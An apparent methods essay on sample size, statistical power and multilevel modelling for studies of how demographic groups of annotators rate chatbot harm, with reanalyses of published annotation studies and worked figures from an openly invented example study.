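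Pei and Jurgens predicted the ratings from gender, race, age and education. Their model had a random intercept for each comment, to allow for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for each annotator. They reported that Black annotators gave significantly higher ratings than other racial groups, that people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people, and that non-binary annotators gave lower ratings than men. Men and women did not differ significantly. They concluded that annotators' backgrounds significantly influence their judgments, and warned that a classifier trained on White annotators' ratings might underestimate how offensive a comment is to Black and Asian people.

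In an appendix to *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) fitted this model again, with and without a random intercept for each annotator. Without it, 14 of the 16 demographic coefficients were significant, but none were once it was included, when the lowest p-value was 0.064. Three of the rows are below. The race coefficients are differences from Asian annotators, and the age coefficient is a difference from people over 65.

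| Group | Coefficient, comment intercepts only | Standard error | p-value | Coefficient, annotator intercepts added | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 0.183 | 0.045 | below 0.001 | 0.187 | 0.160 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic or Latino | −0.406 | 0.078 | below 0.001 | −0.397 | 0.279 | 0.16 |
| Aged 25 to 29 | −0.300 | 0.045 | below 0.001 | −0.297 | 0.159 | 0.06 |

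The coefficients barely changed because nearly everyone rated about 50 comments, so each annotator had roughly equal influence in both models. But the standard errors grew about 3.6-fold. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* gives the formula ρ = (design effect − 1)/(k − 1) for calculating a correlation from a design effect. Squaring the increase in the standard errors gives a design effect of about 12.7, so with k = 50 ratings per person, ρ is about 0.24. The invented study's value of 0.25 is therefore realistic for this kind of task.

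The best estimate is still that Black annotators rated the comments 0.19 points higher than Asian annotators did, but the refit shows that the original analysis overstated the certainty of this estimate. The 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.50. It includes zero, but this doesn't show that the groups agree, because the interval also includes a difference of half a point, which would matter on a five-point scale.

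Some effects may be large enough to remain significant after the correction. Pei and Jurgens used the same kind of model for another POPQUORN task, in which 506 people gave 25,042 ratings of how polite emails were. If that model's standard errors are also too small by a factor of 3.6, the gap between Black and Asian annotators is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.09), but people with a college degree still gave significantly lower ratings than those whose education ended at high school (p ≈ 0.008). This calculation is rough because annotators may vary more or less in judging politeness than in judging offence.

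Small numbers of ratings may also explain a gap that Pei and Jurgens found between racial groups. They compared each group's average score for a comment with the comment's score in an older dataset called Ruddit. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, and they inferred that the Ruddit annotators were probably White. However, in a sample matched to the American population, a comment with 8.7 ratings would have about six from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. An average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating, and noise lowers correlations. If 29% of the variance in a single rating comes from the comment, as the reported agreement of 0.29 suggests, having one rating instead of six would be enough to lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42. The gap is therefore weak evidence about who produced the Ruddit scores.

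Maurer and colleagues list three earlier regression studies of annotator differences, including this one, and none had a random intercept for each annotator.

### More people or more ratings each

The number of annotators affects precision more than the number of ratings, so a recruiter can gain precision by dividing the same work among more people. If 65 people rate ten replies each, the cell still has 650 ratings, but the variance falls to 0.25/65 + 0.75/650 = 0.005. The standard error is then 0.071, half of what it is with 13 people.

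The pay for rating is also the same, at $0.45 per rating, or $292.50 in total. But each additional person adds a fixed cost for the time they need to read the instructions, consent and answer the demographic questions, which is about $3 for five minutes at the study's rate of pay. Finding the person may cost far more. At the screening costs worked out earlier, each annotator in a small cell costs about $304 to find, or about $15 if the same interviews fill all 20 small cells.

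The table shows what $1,000 would buy for one cell under these invented costs.

| Fixed cost per person | 50 ratings each | 10 ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| $3, no screening | 39 people, standard error 0.082 | 133 people, standard error 0.049 |
| $18, screening shared by all small cells | 24 people, standard error 0.105 | 44 people, standard error 0.086 |
| $307, screening for this cell alone | 3 people, standard error 0.297 | 3 people, standard error 0.329 |

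When people are easy to find, asking each of them for 50 ratings wastes money. When they are very hard to find, $1,000 pays for three people either way, and they may as well rate more replies. The number of ratings per person that gives the smallest standard error for a given budget is:

best k = √[(fixed cost per person / cost per rating) × (R/A)]

This comes to about 4, 11 and 45 for the three rows, so the invented study's 50 ratings per person are reasonable only if its annotators are expensive to recruit.

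Very short sessions have other drawbacks. Four ratings are too few for the usual checks on unreliable annotators. Analysts also cannot separate A from R unless at least some annotators rate several replies. The platform may not have 65 members of the cell, in which case 13 people with long sessions may be the best available.

### Extending the result to new replies

A developer usually wants to know how a group will react to replies the chatbot has yet to write. The replies in the study are then a sample too, and they add two more sources of error. Some replies are more harmful than others in everyone's eyes, which gives a between-reply variance, B. A group may also react to particular replies in its own way, for instance to jokes about its religion, which gives a group-by-item variance, G. If the cell's members rate J different replies between them, equally often, the variance becomes:

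variance of the cell average = A/n + R/(n × k) + (B + G)/J

If B is 0.40 and G is 0.05, the last term depends on whether the cell's annotators all rate the same replies or different ones.

| Design for one cell, 650 ratings | Standard error for the study's own replies | Standard error for new replies |
|---|---|---|
| 13 people, all rating the same 50 replies | 0.143 | 0.171 |
| 13 people, each rating 50 different replies | 0.143 | 0.145 |
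| 65 people, all rating the same 10 replies | 0.071 | 0.224 |
| 65 people, each rating 10 different replies | 0.071 | 0.075 |

If a study spreads the work over 65 people but shows them all the same ten replies, it will measure the group's view of those ten very precisely and provide little information about the chatbot in general. Rastogi and colleagues avoided this with DIVE by dividing the images among the members of each cell.

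When two cells rate the same replies, B cancels out of the gap between them because a harmful reply raises both averages equally, but G does not. With 65 people in each cell and the same ten replies, the standard error of the gap is 0.10 for those replies and 0.14 for new ones. Adding annotators could not bring the standard error for new replies below 0.10.

Having each member of a cell rate different replies gives the most precise overall average for the cell but the least precise estimate for any single reply. Each reply then gets only one rating from the cell, with a standard error of 1 point. If all 13 members rated the same reply, their average would have a standard error of 0.28 points. A developer who needs to know how a group sees a particular reply should therefore have the whole cell rate it.

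### Research on dividing a fixed budget

Most research on dividing a fixed number of ratings between items and people concerns comparisons of AI systems. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated evaluations with different numbers of items and ratings per item. They found that for every dataset they tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough on at least one measure of performance, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) explain that the best split depends on the measure. Adding items helps most when testing whether a system matches the majority's answer, but testing whether it reproduces the range of human opinion requires more annotators per item.

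Simulations of this kind can ignore which annotator gave each rating. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the simulator draws ratings from a separate distribution for each item, so no simulated person is severe across many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested the effect of this omission by simulating studies with repeated draws from real datasets. They compared a system that matched human ratings with one whose responses they had changed at random in 30% of cases. When they kept each annotator's ratings in DICES-350 together instead of drawing separately for each conversation, the p-value for accuracy with 5,000 ratings rose from 0.019 to 0.045. In a dataset of social media comments where the same people had rated batches of 20, keeping the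 batches together raised the number of ratings needed for significance by a factor of two to five, depending on the measure.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, give the opposite advice about ratings per item. They used nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators to test how often repeated studies would rank translation systems in the same order. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. They caution that the better choice depends on whether annotators or items add more noise, and that it may differ for people without expert training. Rankings were also much more stable when the same person rated every system's translation of a document, partly because this keeps a lenient annotator from raising only one system's scores.

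None of this advice applies directly to crossed groups. If each annotator gives 50 ratings, 1,000 ratings come from only 20 annotators, too few to put even one person in each of the invented study's 90 cells. Ten ratings per reply may be enough to compare two chatbots, but they would come from at most ten cells. The precision of a cell average depends mostly on the number of people in the cell, and the next section uses that number to calculate which gaps a study can detect.

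Published studies often do not report that number. Steen and Markert point out that 100 summaries with three ratings each could have been rated by three people or by 300, and only 26 of the 95 studies they surveyed described the full design. Datasets also need an identifier that links each person's ratings, which Pandita and colleagues found missing from many public benchmarks. Without one, nobody can estimate the between-annotator variance or repeat the kind of check Maurer and colleagues made.

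## How many annotators it takes to detect a gap or an interaction

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can calculate the smallest gap their study is likely to detect. An observed gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed gaps vary around the true gap, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only about half the time. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The minimum detectable gap is therefore about 2.8 standard errors, which is also the figure Gelman and Carlin (2014) give in *Beyond Power Calculations*.

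The gap between two cells of n people each has a standard error of √(2V/n), where V is the variance of one annotator's average rating. In the invented study V is 0.265, which is the between-annotator variance of 0.25 plus a small residual part (0.75/50). Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

people per cell = 2 × 2.8² × V / gap² ≈ 15.7 × V / gap²

Because the gap is squared, a gap half as large takes four times as many people.

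The table applies the same rule to the study's 1,200 annotators. Unless otherwise noted, it assumes equal allocation and an analysis that adjusts for the other attributes.

| Comparison | People on each side | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two small cells under a proportional quota | 2 and 2 | 1.44 |
| Two cells | 13 and 13 | 0.57 |
| One cell and everyone else | 13 and 1,187 | 0.40 |
| Women and men of one nationality | 120 and 120 | 0.19 |
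| Two nationalities | 240 and 240 | 0.13 |
| Women and men | 600 and 600 | 0.08 |

With the same pool, analysts can therefore detect a gender gap of less than a tenth of a point, but only very large gaps between individual cells. If they estimate the variance from only the two cells of 13, the detectable gap rises slightly, to about 0.59. Comparing a cell with everyone else lowers the detectable gap because nearly all of the remaining error comes from that one cell.

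Gaps between groups of people are also harder to detect than gaps between chatbots. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) advise psychologists to put every participant in both conditions where possible, so that differences in how harshly people rate cancel out. If 13 annotators each rated 25 replies from each of two chatbots, and did not differ in which chatbot they preferred, they could detect a gap of 0.19 points. A demographic comparison cannot use this design because each annotator belongs to only one cell.

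### What smaller gaps would cost

To have 80% power to detect a gap of a given size between any two of the 90 cells, the developer needs enough annotators in every cell.

| Gap to detect | People per cell | People in 90 cells | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 1,530 | $34,000 |
| 0.4 | 26 | 2,340 | $53,000 |
| 0.3 | 47 | 4,230 | $95,000 |
| 0.2 | 104 | 9,360 | $211,000 |
| 0.1 | 416 | 37,440 | $842,000 |

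Detecting an effect of 0.2 points would cost nearly eight times the study's $27,000 budget, and finding the annotators may be harder than paying them. A recruiter would have to screen about 52,000 people to find 104 in a cell that makes up 0.2% of the population, and few platforms have enough members of such a group.

Shorter sessions would save money if annotators are easy to find. If each annotator gives 10 ratings instead of 50, V rises to 0.325 and each cell needs 128 people. Including the fixed cost of $3 per person, the total is about $86,000, compared with $239,000 for the longer sessions.

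The developer could save far more by naming the comparisons that matter in advance. Comparing two cells of 104 people each takes 208 annotators and $4,680 in pay. With 90 cells there are 4,005 possible pairs, and testing them all produces false findings. Limiting those requires a stricter threshold and therefore even larger cells.

### Why interactions cost more

Detecting an interaction takes more annotators than detecting a gap. This is easiest to see in a pool of N people in which every attribute has two equally common values. Let σ = √V be the standard deviation of annotators' average ratings.

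A gap on one attribute is the difference between the averages of two groups of N/2 people. Each average has a variance of 2σ²/N, and the variances add up to 4σ²/N, so the standard error is 2σ/√N. An interaction between two attributes combines the averages of four cells of N/4 people. Each average has a variance of 4σ²/N, and the four add up to 16σ²/N, so the standard error is 4σ/√N. Each attribute added to the interaction doubles the number of cells and halves the number of people in each, so the variance quadruples and the standard error doubles.

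For a pool of 1,200 with the invented study's variances, the results are as follows.

| Attributes crossed | Cells | People per cell | Standard error | Minimum detectable size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a gap) | 2 | 600 | 2σ/√N = 0.030 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 4 | 300 | 4σ/√N = 0.059 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 8 | 150 | 8σ/√N = 0.119 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 16 | 75 | 16σ/√N = 0.238 | 0.67 |

In a three-way interaction, for example, older women see more harm in the replies than the separate effects of age and gender account for, and this excess is larger in one country than in another. To detect a three-way interaction as small as the smallest gender gap it can detect now, the study would need 16 times as many people, or 19,200.

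The invented study's actual attributes have up to five values, so its cells are even smaller. A test of whether the gender gap differs between Indians and Germans compares four groups of 120 people, and the minimum detectable difference is 0.26 points. Among older conservatives, the same test compares four cells of 13, and the minimum rises to 0.80 points, a fifth of the whole scale. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 points among any four cells would take 208 people per cell, twice as many as detecting a gap of that size between two cells. Recruiting that many people for all 90 cells would cost $421,000 in annotator pay.

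Defining the interaction differently does not change how many annotators are needed to detect it. If analysts measure it from the overall average, the 0.4-point interaction in the earlier table of ratings becomes a deviation of 0.1 in each cell. But its standard error also falls to a quarter of its previous size, so the power stays the same.

### The factor of 16

Interactions may also be smaller than the gaps they modify. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) combines this disadvantage with the interaction's larger standard error. It starts from a study with 80% power to detect a main effect, meaning the average effect across both groups. The main effect is then 2.8 standard errors from zero. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, so an interaction half the size of the main effect is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the study has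 about 10% power to detect it. Because 0.7 is a quarter of 2.8, detecting the interaction with 80% power takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

The 16-fold increase in sample size is the product of two factors of four. One comes from having balanced cells, and the other from assuming that the interaction is half the main effect. If women rate replies 0.45 points higher than men among older annotators and 0.15 points higher among younger ones, the average gender gap and the interaction are both 0.30, so detecting the interaction takes only four times the sample needed to detect the average gap. In the earlier table, the gender gap was 0.8 among older annotators and 0.4 among younger ones. The average gap was therefore 0.6 and the interaction 0.4, which makes the factor nine.

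When commenters challenged the assumption, Gelman replied that the factor of 16 holds for one particular set of assumptions, and that an interaction half the size of the main effect is a useful starting point. In a follow-up, Gelman (2023) says he means effects that vary between groups but stay fairly stable. If an effect exists in only one of two groups, the interaction is twice the average effect, and detecting either takes the same sample size.

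Annotators' ratings may not be stable in this way. Homan and colleagues estimated a gender gap that ran in opposite directions in different ethnic groups. In such cases the average gap can be close to zero while the interaction is large, so multiplying the sample needed for the average gap is a poor way to find the sample needed for the interaction. Researchers should instead calculate the sample from the interaction they expect, and treat the factor of 16 as a warning that a study sized to detect gaps may be too small to detect interactions.

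A regression table can hide the difference in precision between main effects and interactions. In one of Gelman's simulations, with 1,000 people and a standard deviation of 10, the standard errors were 0.63 for each main effect and 1.26 for the interaction. When he coded the two groups on each attribute as 0 and 1 instead of −0.5 and 0.5, the standard error for each main effect rose to 0.89. The "gender" coefficient then measured the gap only among people coded 0 on the other attribute, who were half the sample. In the earlier table, with younger people coded 0, the gender coefficient would be 0.4, although the average gender gap is 0.6.

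Data Colada, a blog about research methods, covers the case where a study has already found an effect and a second condition reduces it by 70%. If the original study had 100 people in two cells, detecting the reduction with the same power takes 800 people in four cells. With annotators, the original study might compare 100 German women and men, and the larger one might test whether the gender gap is 70% smaller among Indians.

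Data Colada also describes how researchers often conclude that two gaps differ because one is significant and the other is not. This mistake makes an interaction look easier to establish than it is. Suppose the invented study finds a gap of 0.45 points between older and younger conservative women in Brazil (p ≈ 0.03) and a gap of 0.30 points in Nigeria (p ≈ 0.14). The two gaps differ by 0.15 points, with a standard error of 0.29 (p ≈ 0.6), so the study gives almost no reason to think that the gap differs between the countries.

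### Exaggerated and reversed gaps

When a study with low power detects a true gap, it tends to overestimate the gap's size. With 13 people in each of two cells, the standard error of the gap is 0.20 points, so only observed gaps of at least 0.40 points are significant. If the true gap is 0.2 points, every significant result in the right direction is at least double the true gap.

Gelman and Carlin propose calculating two quantities besides power. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their direction, divided by the true size. The Type S error rate (S stands for "sign") is the share of significant estimates that point the wrong way. For two cells of 13 in the invented study, their formulas give:

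| True gap | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 24% | 9.5 |
| 0.10 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 0.40 | 51% | below 0.1% | 1.4 |
| 0.57 | 80% | close to zero | 1.1 |

With a true gap of 0.2 points, about one study in six would find a significant difference, and their estimates would average 0.50 points. Wrong signs become common only when the true gap is very small compared with the standard error. An interaction of 0.2 points among four such cells is almost exactly 0.7 standard errors, the case Gelman describes. The study would detect it about 11% of the time, and the significant estimates would average more than three times the true size.

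Large studies can have this problem too. Gelman and Carlin examined a study of 2,972 people that reported that 56% of the first children of very attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was significant (p = 0.015), with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. But most known influences on the sex of babies, such as the parents' age, shift the share of girls by less than two points, and Gelman and Carlin expected any effect of beauty to be well under one point. If the true difference were 0.3 points, significant results would exaggerate it 25-fold on average, and about 40% of them would have the wrong sign.

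Statisticians disagree about how useful these measures are. *Beyond Power Calculations* recommends them both before and after data collection. Yet Gelman (2016) wrote in *More on my paper with John Carlin* that he would not typically use them himself, because he did not want to summarise results by their significance. In *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, Lakens (2025) found this surprising because *Beyond Power Calculations* had recommended them more forcefully.

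*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the measures do not help researchers design studies or interpret results properly. It recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum instead of whether it differs from zero. If the developer regards gaps below 0.1 points as negligible, the observed gap between two cells of 13 must exceed about 0.5 points for the whole 95% interval to lie above that minimum. The paper also prefers reporting the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that could be significant, which is 0.40 points for these two cells.

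That figure is easier to report than an exaggeration ratio because it requires no guess about the true gap. However, readers need some idea of how large the true gap could be before they can use the figure to tell that a significant result is exaggerated. The exaggeration comes entirely from selecting significant results, so if the developer publishes the estimate and interval for every cell, significant or not, overestimates and underestimates balance out on average.

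### Choosing a plausible gap

The most important input to the formula for the number of annotators is a guess at the true gap. A published estimate from an earlier study is the obvious source for this guess, but it may be exaggerated. Suppose the true gap is 0.2 points, and a team with 13 people per cell finds a gap of 0.50, the average among significant results at that sample size. If the team plans a follow-up to detect 0.50, it will recruit 17 people per cell and have only about 20% power to detect the true gap. The follow-up will probably miss the gap, and the team may wrongly conclude that the groups agree.

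A small pilot study doesn't solve this, because its estimate of the gap is about as noisy as the result of the study it is meant to help plan. Researchers are also more likely to go ahead when the pilot happens to show a large gap. A pilot is more useful for estimating the variances, because people from all cells can contribute to those estimates.

Calculating power afterwards from the study's own result only restates the p-value. If we assume the true gap equals the observed one, a p-value of exactly 0.05 gives a power of about 50%, whatever the sample size. Steen and Markert based their power simulations on the differences they had observed between summarisation programs. They acknowledged that this probably overestimated the power, and they used the results only to compare designs.

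Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of effect sizes drawn from outside the study, such as from systematic reviews and better-known effects of a similar kind. Their example is an estimate that a policy in part of China had shortened lives by 5.5 years, with an interval from 0.8 to 10.2. Heavy smoking shortens life by about eight years, so they advise planning a new study around a loss much smaller than 5.5 years.

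The same approach can supply a range for harm ratings. In the image ratings collected by Rastogi and colleagues, a woman gave a higher score than a man with a probability of 0.55. If the ratings were roughly normal, that would be a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations, or 0.18 points in the invented study, where single ratings of a reply have a standard deviation of 1. The probability of 0.503 for their youngest and oldest annotators corresponds to 0.01 points. Some gaps in the offensiveness ratings that Maurer and colleagues reanalysed were 0.3 or 0.4 points, though these estimates were very uncertain. Planning for gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points therefore seems reasonable. Planning for 0.5 would be risky, and planning for the 34-point gap in the hand-picked lynching conversation would be even riskier.

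Some researchers instead plan for the smallest gap that would matter in practice. Gelman and Carlin object that this gap may be much larger than any likely to exist, which would make the calculated power unrealistic. Their objection is sound if the aim is to find a significant difference, but a developer may also want to rule out a large gap. With 51 people in each of two cells, the 95% interval extends about 0.2 points to either side of the estimate, so an observed gap near zero would exclude a true gap much above 0.2. Detecting a gap of 0.2 with 80% power would take twice as many people per cell.

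### When the replies are also a sample

If two cells rate the same J replies, extending the result to new replies adds 2G/J to the variance of the gap between them, where G is the group-by-item variance (0.05 in the invented study).

Recruiting more people does not reduce this term, so power levels off, and Judd and colleagues show that it can do so well below 100%. With ten shared replies, the power to detect a gap of 0.2 points never exceeds about 52%, and the minimum detectable gap never falls below 0.28 points. With 50 shared replies, that minimum can fall to about 0.13 points.

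Judd and colleagues cite a review of one area of psychology in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets (the people or objects that participants judged). They advise enlarging whichever sample contributes more to the error. For cells of 13 annotators who rate the same 50 replies, that means recruiting more annotators, because accounting for error from the replies raises the minimum detectable gap only from 0.57 to 0.58.

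They also note that a more uniform group of participants gives more power but supports only narrower conclusions. For instance, recruiting only university graduates might reduce the spread in severity within each cell, but the study would no longer describe the views of older conservative women in general.

### Estimating power by simulation

The formulas assume equal cells, complete data and normally distributed ratings. Simulation can avoid those assumptions. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes a general simulation procedure for language technology. Researchers generate many artificial datasets containing the effect they expect, analyse each as they would the real data, and count how often they find a significant effect in the right direction.

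For experiments in which people compare two systems, the procedure needs seven numbers: the baseline rating, the effect, the residual variance, and four variances for how annotators and items differ overall and in their response to each system. A study of demographic gaps needs one variance fewer, because nobody belongs to both groups. Applied to the invented study, the steps are:

1. Set the true average of every cell, including a gap of 0.2 points between the two cells of interest.
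2. Draw the replies. Each gets a general harmfulness, with a variance of 0.40, and a separate adjustment for each cell, with a variance of 0.05.
3. Draw a severity for each annotator, with a variance of 0.25, and use it for all of that person's ratings.
4. Assign the replies as the real study would. Each rating is the sum of the cell average, the reply's two values, the annotator's severity and a residual with a variance of 0.75, rounded to a whole number from 1 to 5.
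5. Delete some annotators at random, or more from some cells than from others, to imitate the losses from quality checks.
6. Fit the regression planned for the real data, with its random intercepts, and record the estimated gap and its p-value.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 several thousand times. The power is the share of datasets with a significant gap in the right direction.

Researchers can also calculate the exaggeration ratio and the share of wrong signs from the stored estimates. With 5,000 datasets, a simulated power near 80% has an error of about one percentage point either way. Before adding rounding and missing people, researchers should check that the simulation agrees with the formula, which gives a power of about 17% for cells of 13. A large disagreement would suggest a mistake in the code or the formula.

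Reusing each annotator's severity, as in step 3, affects both the estimated power and the best design. When Pandita and colleagues kept track of annotators across items, the best number of annotators per conversation in the DICES data rose from 40 to 100 on one measure.

Cole, Abitante and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers can also use simulations to find ways to gain power without recruiting more people. In the invented study, oversampling reduces the minimum detectable gap between a small cell and a large one from 1.06 to 0.53 points while keeping the total at 1,200 annotators.

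Card and colleagues used their method to assess human evaluations presented at EMNLP 2019, a major language-processing conference. The most common design had three annotators and 100 items. Published papers rarely report how much annotators vary, so the researchers took typical variances from a few large public datasets. With those variances, the design had less than 80% power unless two systems differed by at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

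Later papers report power analyses, but often for quantities other than group gaps. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) describes a plan for 200 dialogues with five annotators each, which had 80% power to detect even slight agreement, an intraclass correlation of about 0.06. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of chatbots that yield to users on medical questions, used 5,000 simulated datasets to estimate its power to show that human labels agreed with an AI judge's, and found it was nearly 100%. Two people had labelled all 480 items. That can be enough to check an AI judge against those two people, but it wouldn't allow a comparison between demographic groups, however many items they labelled, because each group would have only one person.

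## Estimating thin cells by borrowing information from the others

An average cell in the invented study has only 13 annotators, but hundreds of other annotators share some of its attributes. With equal allocation, the study has 240 Indians, 600 women, 400 people aged 50 or over and 400 conservatives. If the views of older conservative Indian women mostly reflect the separate effects of those four attributes, analysts can use partial pooling, which predicts the cell's average from the large groups and then adjusts the prediction using the cell's own 13 members.

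### Partial pooling step by step

1. Fit a regression with a separate effect for each attribute and no interactions. This gives every cell an additive prediction, say 3.4 for this one.
2. Calculate the cell's own average, say 3.8, and its sampling variance. For 13 people who each rate 50 replies, the variance is 0.265/13 = 0.0204.
3. Estimate τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true cell averages around their additive predictions. If τ is 0.10, about 95% of cells lie within 0.2 points of the prediction.
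4. Calculate the weight on the cell's own data, τ²/(τ² + sampling variance). Here it is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0204) = 0.33.
5. Move that fraction of the way from the prediction to the cell's own average: 3.4 + 0.33 × 0.4 = 3.53.

The weight depends heavily on the number of people in the cell. The last column below treats the additive prediction as exact.

| People in cell | Standard error of own average | Weight on own data | Pooled estimate | Standard error of pooled estimate |
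|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.297 | 0.10 | 3.44 | 0.095 |
| 13 | 0.143 | 0.33 | 3.53 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 0.051 | 0.79 | 3.72 | 0.046 |

In a cell with three people, the estimate comes almost entirely from the prediction. A cell needs about 27 people before its own data count for half of the estimate. An empty cell has a weight of zero, so its estimate is the additive prediction, which leaves out any interaction in that cell.

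The additive prediction has some error too, because analysts estimate it from 1,200 people. With that error included, the typical error for a cell of 13 people is 0.143 points if analysts use only the cell's own average, 0.106 if they use only the prediction, and 0.091 if they combine the two.

*Know your population and know your model* (2019), an introduction to these methods, describes pooling as a continuum from τ = 0, where every cell gets its additive prediction, to very large τ, where every cell keeps its own average. A multilevel model estimates τ from how much the cells differ from their predictions beyond what sampling error would produce.

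The estimate of τ is uncertain. If the true τ is 0.10, estimates from 90 cells of 13 people would mostly fall between 0.04 and 0.14, which gives a cell's own average a weight between 0.06 and 0.50. A Bayesian model can carry this uncertainty into the intervals for the cells. The model also needs a random intercept for each annotator. Without one, it would treat a cell's 650 ratings as independent and put the sampling variance at 0.0015. Even with the correct τ, the cell's own average would then get a weight of 0.87, and the model would hardly pool the cells.

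### From cells to a population

Multilevel regression with poststratification uses pooled cell estimates to describe a population. Analysts first model the cells as above. They then multiply each cell's estimate by its share of the population and add up the results:

population average = sum over cells of (population share × estimated cell average)

For a subgroup such as all older women, they use the shares within that subgroup.

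Ordinary weighting cannot estimate an empty cell. According to *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019), the usual remedies are to match only the margins, which ignores interactions, or to merge cells. A multilevel model still estimates the empty cell, and *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) notes that this is possible even when cells outnumber respondents.

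A poor estimate for one small cell has little effect on the population average. In the invented study, an error of 0.3 points in a cell with 0.2% of the population changes the average by 0.0006 points. Errors in the population shares can matter far more, and the shares are often unknown when the cells include politics.

Suppose 40% of a country's adults are 50 or over and 30% are conservative, but no source reports the two together. The model has estimated these averages:

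| | Not conservative | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 50 and over | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Older conservatives could make up any share p of the population from 0 to 30%. The population average is 2.88 + 0.4p, so it lies between 2.88 and 3.00. The 0.4 is the interaction between age and politics. If there were no interaction, the average would not depend on p, and the two margins would be enough to calculate it.

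The average for a single group is more sensitive. For people aged 50 and over it is 3.0 + 2p, which ranges from 3.0 to 3.6. Removing the interaction only narrows the range to 3.0 to 3.3, because the average still depends on how many older people are conservative. Researchers can therefore estimate every cell well and still not know how older people in the country see the chatbot.

*Embedded Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2022) simulated a similar situation. When the sample's mix of people within subgroups differed from the population's, the standard method's 95% intervals contained the true subgroup value at most 0.5% of the time. Versions that also estimated the unknown population counts raised that share to at least 87%.

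*Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) reviews what political scientists do when joint counts are missing. The simplest option is to leave out the variable, but this can bias the estimates if the variable predicts opinion. Another is to assume the variables are independent, which would put older conservatives at 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the population in the example. A third is to take the joint distribution from a survey and rake it to the known margins. A fourth is to fit a model that predicts politics from age, gender and education, and use it to fill in the census table.

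Raking and imputation both assume that attributes are related in the population as they are in the survey. Researchers also tend to apply one national pattern to every region, because regional samples are too small. The equivalent in the invented study would be to assume that age and politics are related in Nigeria as they are in the United States. That would be hard to defend, because "conservative" means something different in each country.

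Marbach proposes reporting the whole range of estimates that the known margins allow, as in the example above. The two ends of the range are found by linear programming. For a set of Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to separate regions with high support from those with low support. The ranges account only for uncertainty from the missing counts, so analysts still have to add the sampling error.

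### The models of Homan and colleagues

The best-known application of multilevel models to crossed groups of annotators is the 2023 study by Homan and colleagues. It covers 252 annotators and 1,340 conversations between people and a chatbot. Between 60 and 104 annotators rated each conversation by answering 16 to 24 safety questions about it. The researchers coded the conversation as unsafe if any answer was "unsafe", as unsure if none was "unsafe" but any was "unsure", and otherwise as safe.

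The models are ordinal probit models, which assume that each annotator perceives risk on a continuous scale and that two thresholds divide the scale into safe, unsure and unsafe. The scale's unit is the standard deviation of the random variation in a single judgment. Every model has random intercepts for annotators and conversations. The additive model includes race or ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection. The intersectional model adds 49 terms for the interactions between race or ethnicity and each of the other four variables. It has no interaction between gender and age and no three-way interactions, so its prediction for older South Asian women still relies partly on adding separate effects.

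| Model | Expected log predictive density | Marginal R² | Conditional R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators and conversations only | −56,412 | 0 | 0.588 |
| Additive | −47,374 | 0.281 | 0.604 |
| Intersectional | −47,349 | 0.297 | 0.604 |

Expected log predictive density measures how much probability a model assigns to ratings it was not fitted to, and higher is better. Marginal R² is the share of variance that the demographic terms and the phase account for, and conditional R² also includes the variance due to differences between individual annotators and conversations.

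The interactions improved the density by 25, spread over as many as 101,286 ratings, which raises the probability of a typical rating by about 0.03% of its value. Homan and colleagues give no standard error for the improvement, so it could be due to chance. They acknowledge that the two models had roughly the same predictive power, but argue that the intersectional one gives more meaningful estimates.

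However, even a large demographic interaction would barely affect this comparison. The density comes from predicting one left-out rating at a time, and the model has already estimated the annotator's severity from their other ratings. Adding that the annotator is an East Asian woman barely improves the prediction. Conditional R² did not change for the same reason. A fairer test would leave out all of an annotator's ratings at once and predict them from demographics alone.

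The much larger improvement from the first model to the second, about 9,000, is also misleading. Race is missing for 44 annotators, and if the software dropped them from the demographic models, those models were predicting fewer ratings.

The remaining spread between annotators is more informative. If the interactions capture real differences, the individual intercepts should vary less when the model includes them. The standard deviation of the intercepts is 0.90 in the additive model and 0.81 in the intersectional one, after taking logarithms of the exponentiated values in the appendix. The intervals overlap, so this is only modest evidence that the interactions explain some of the variation between annotators.

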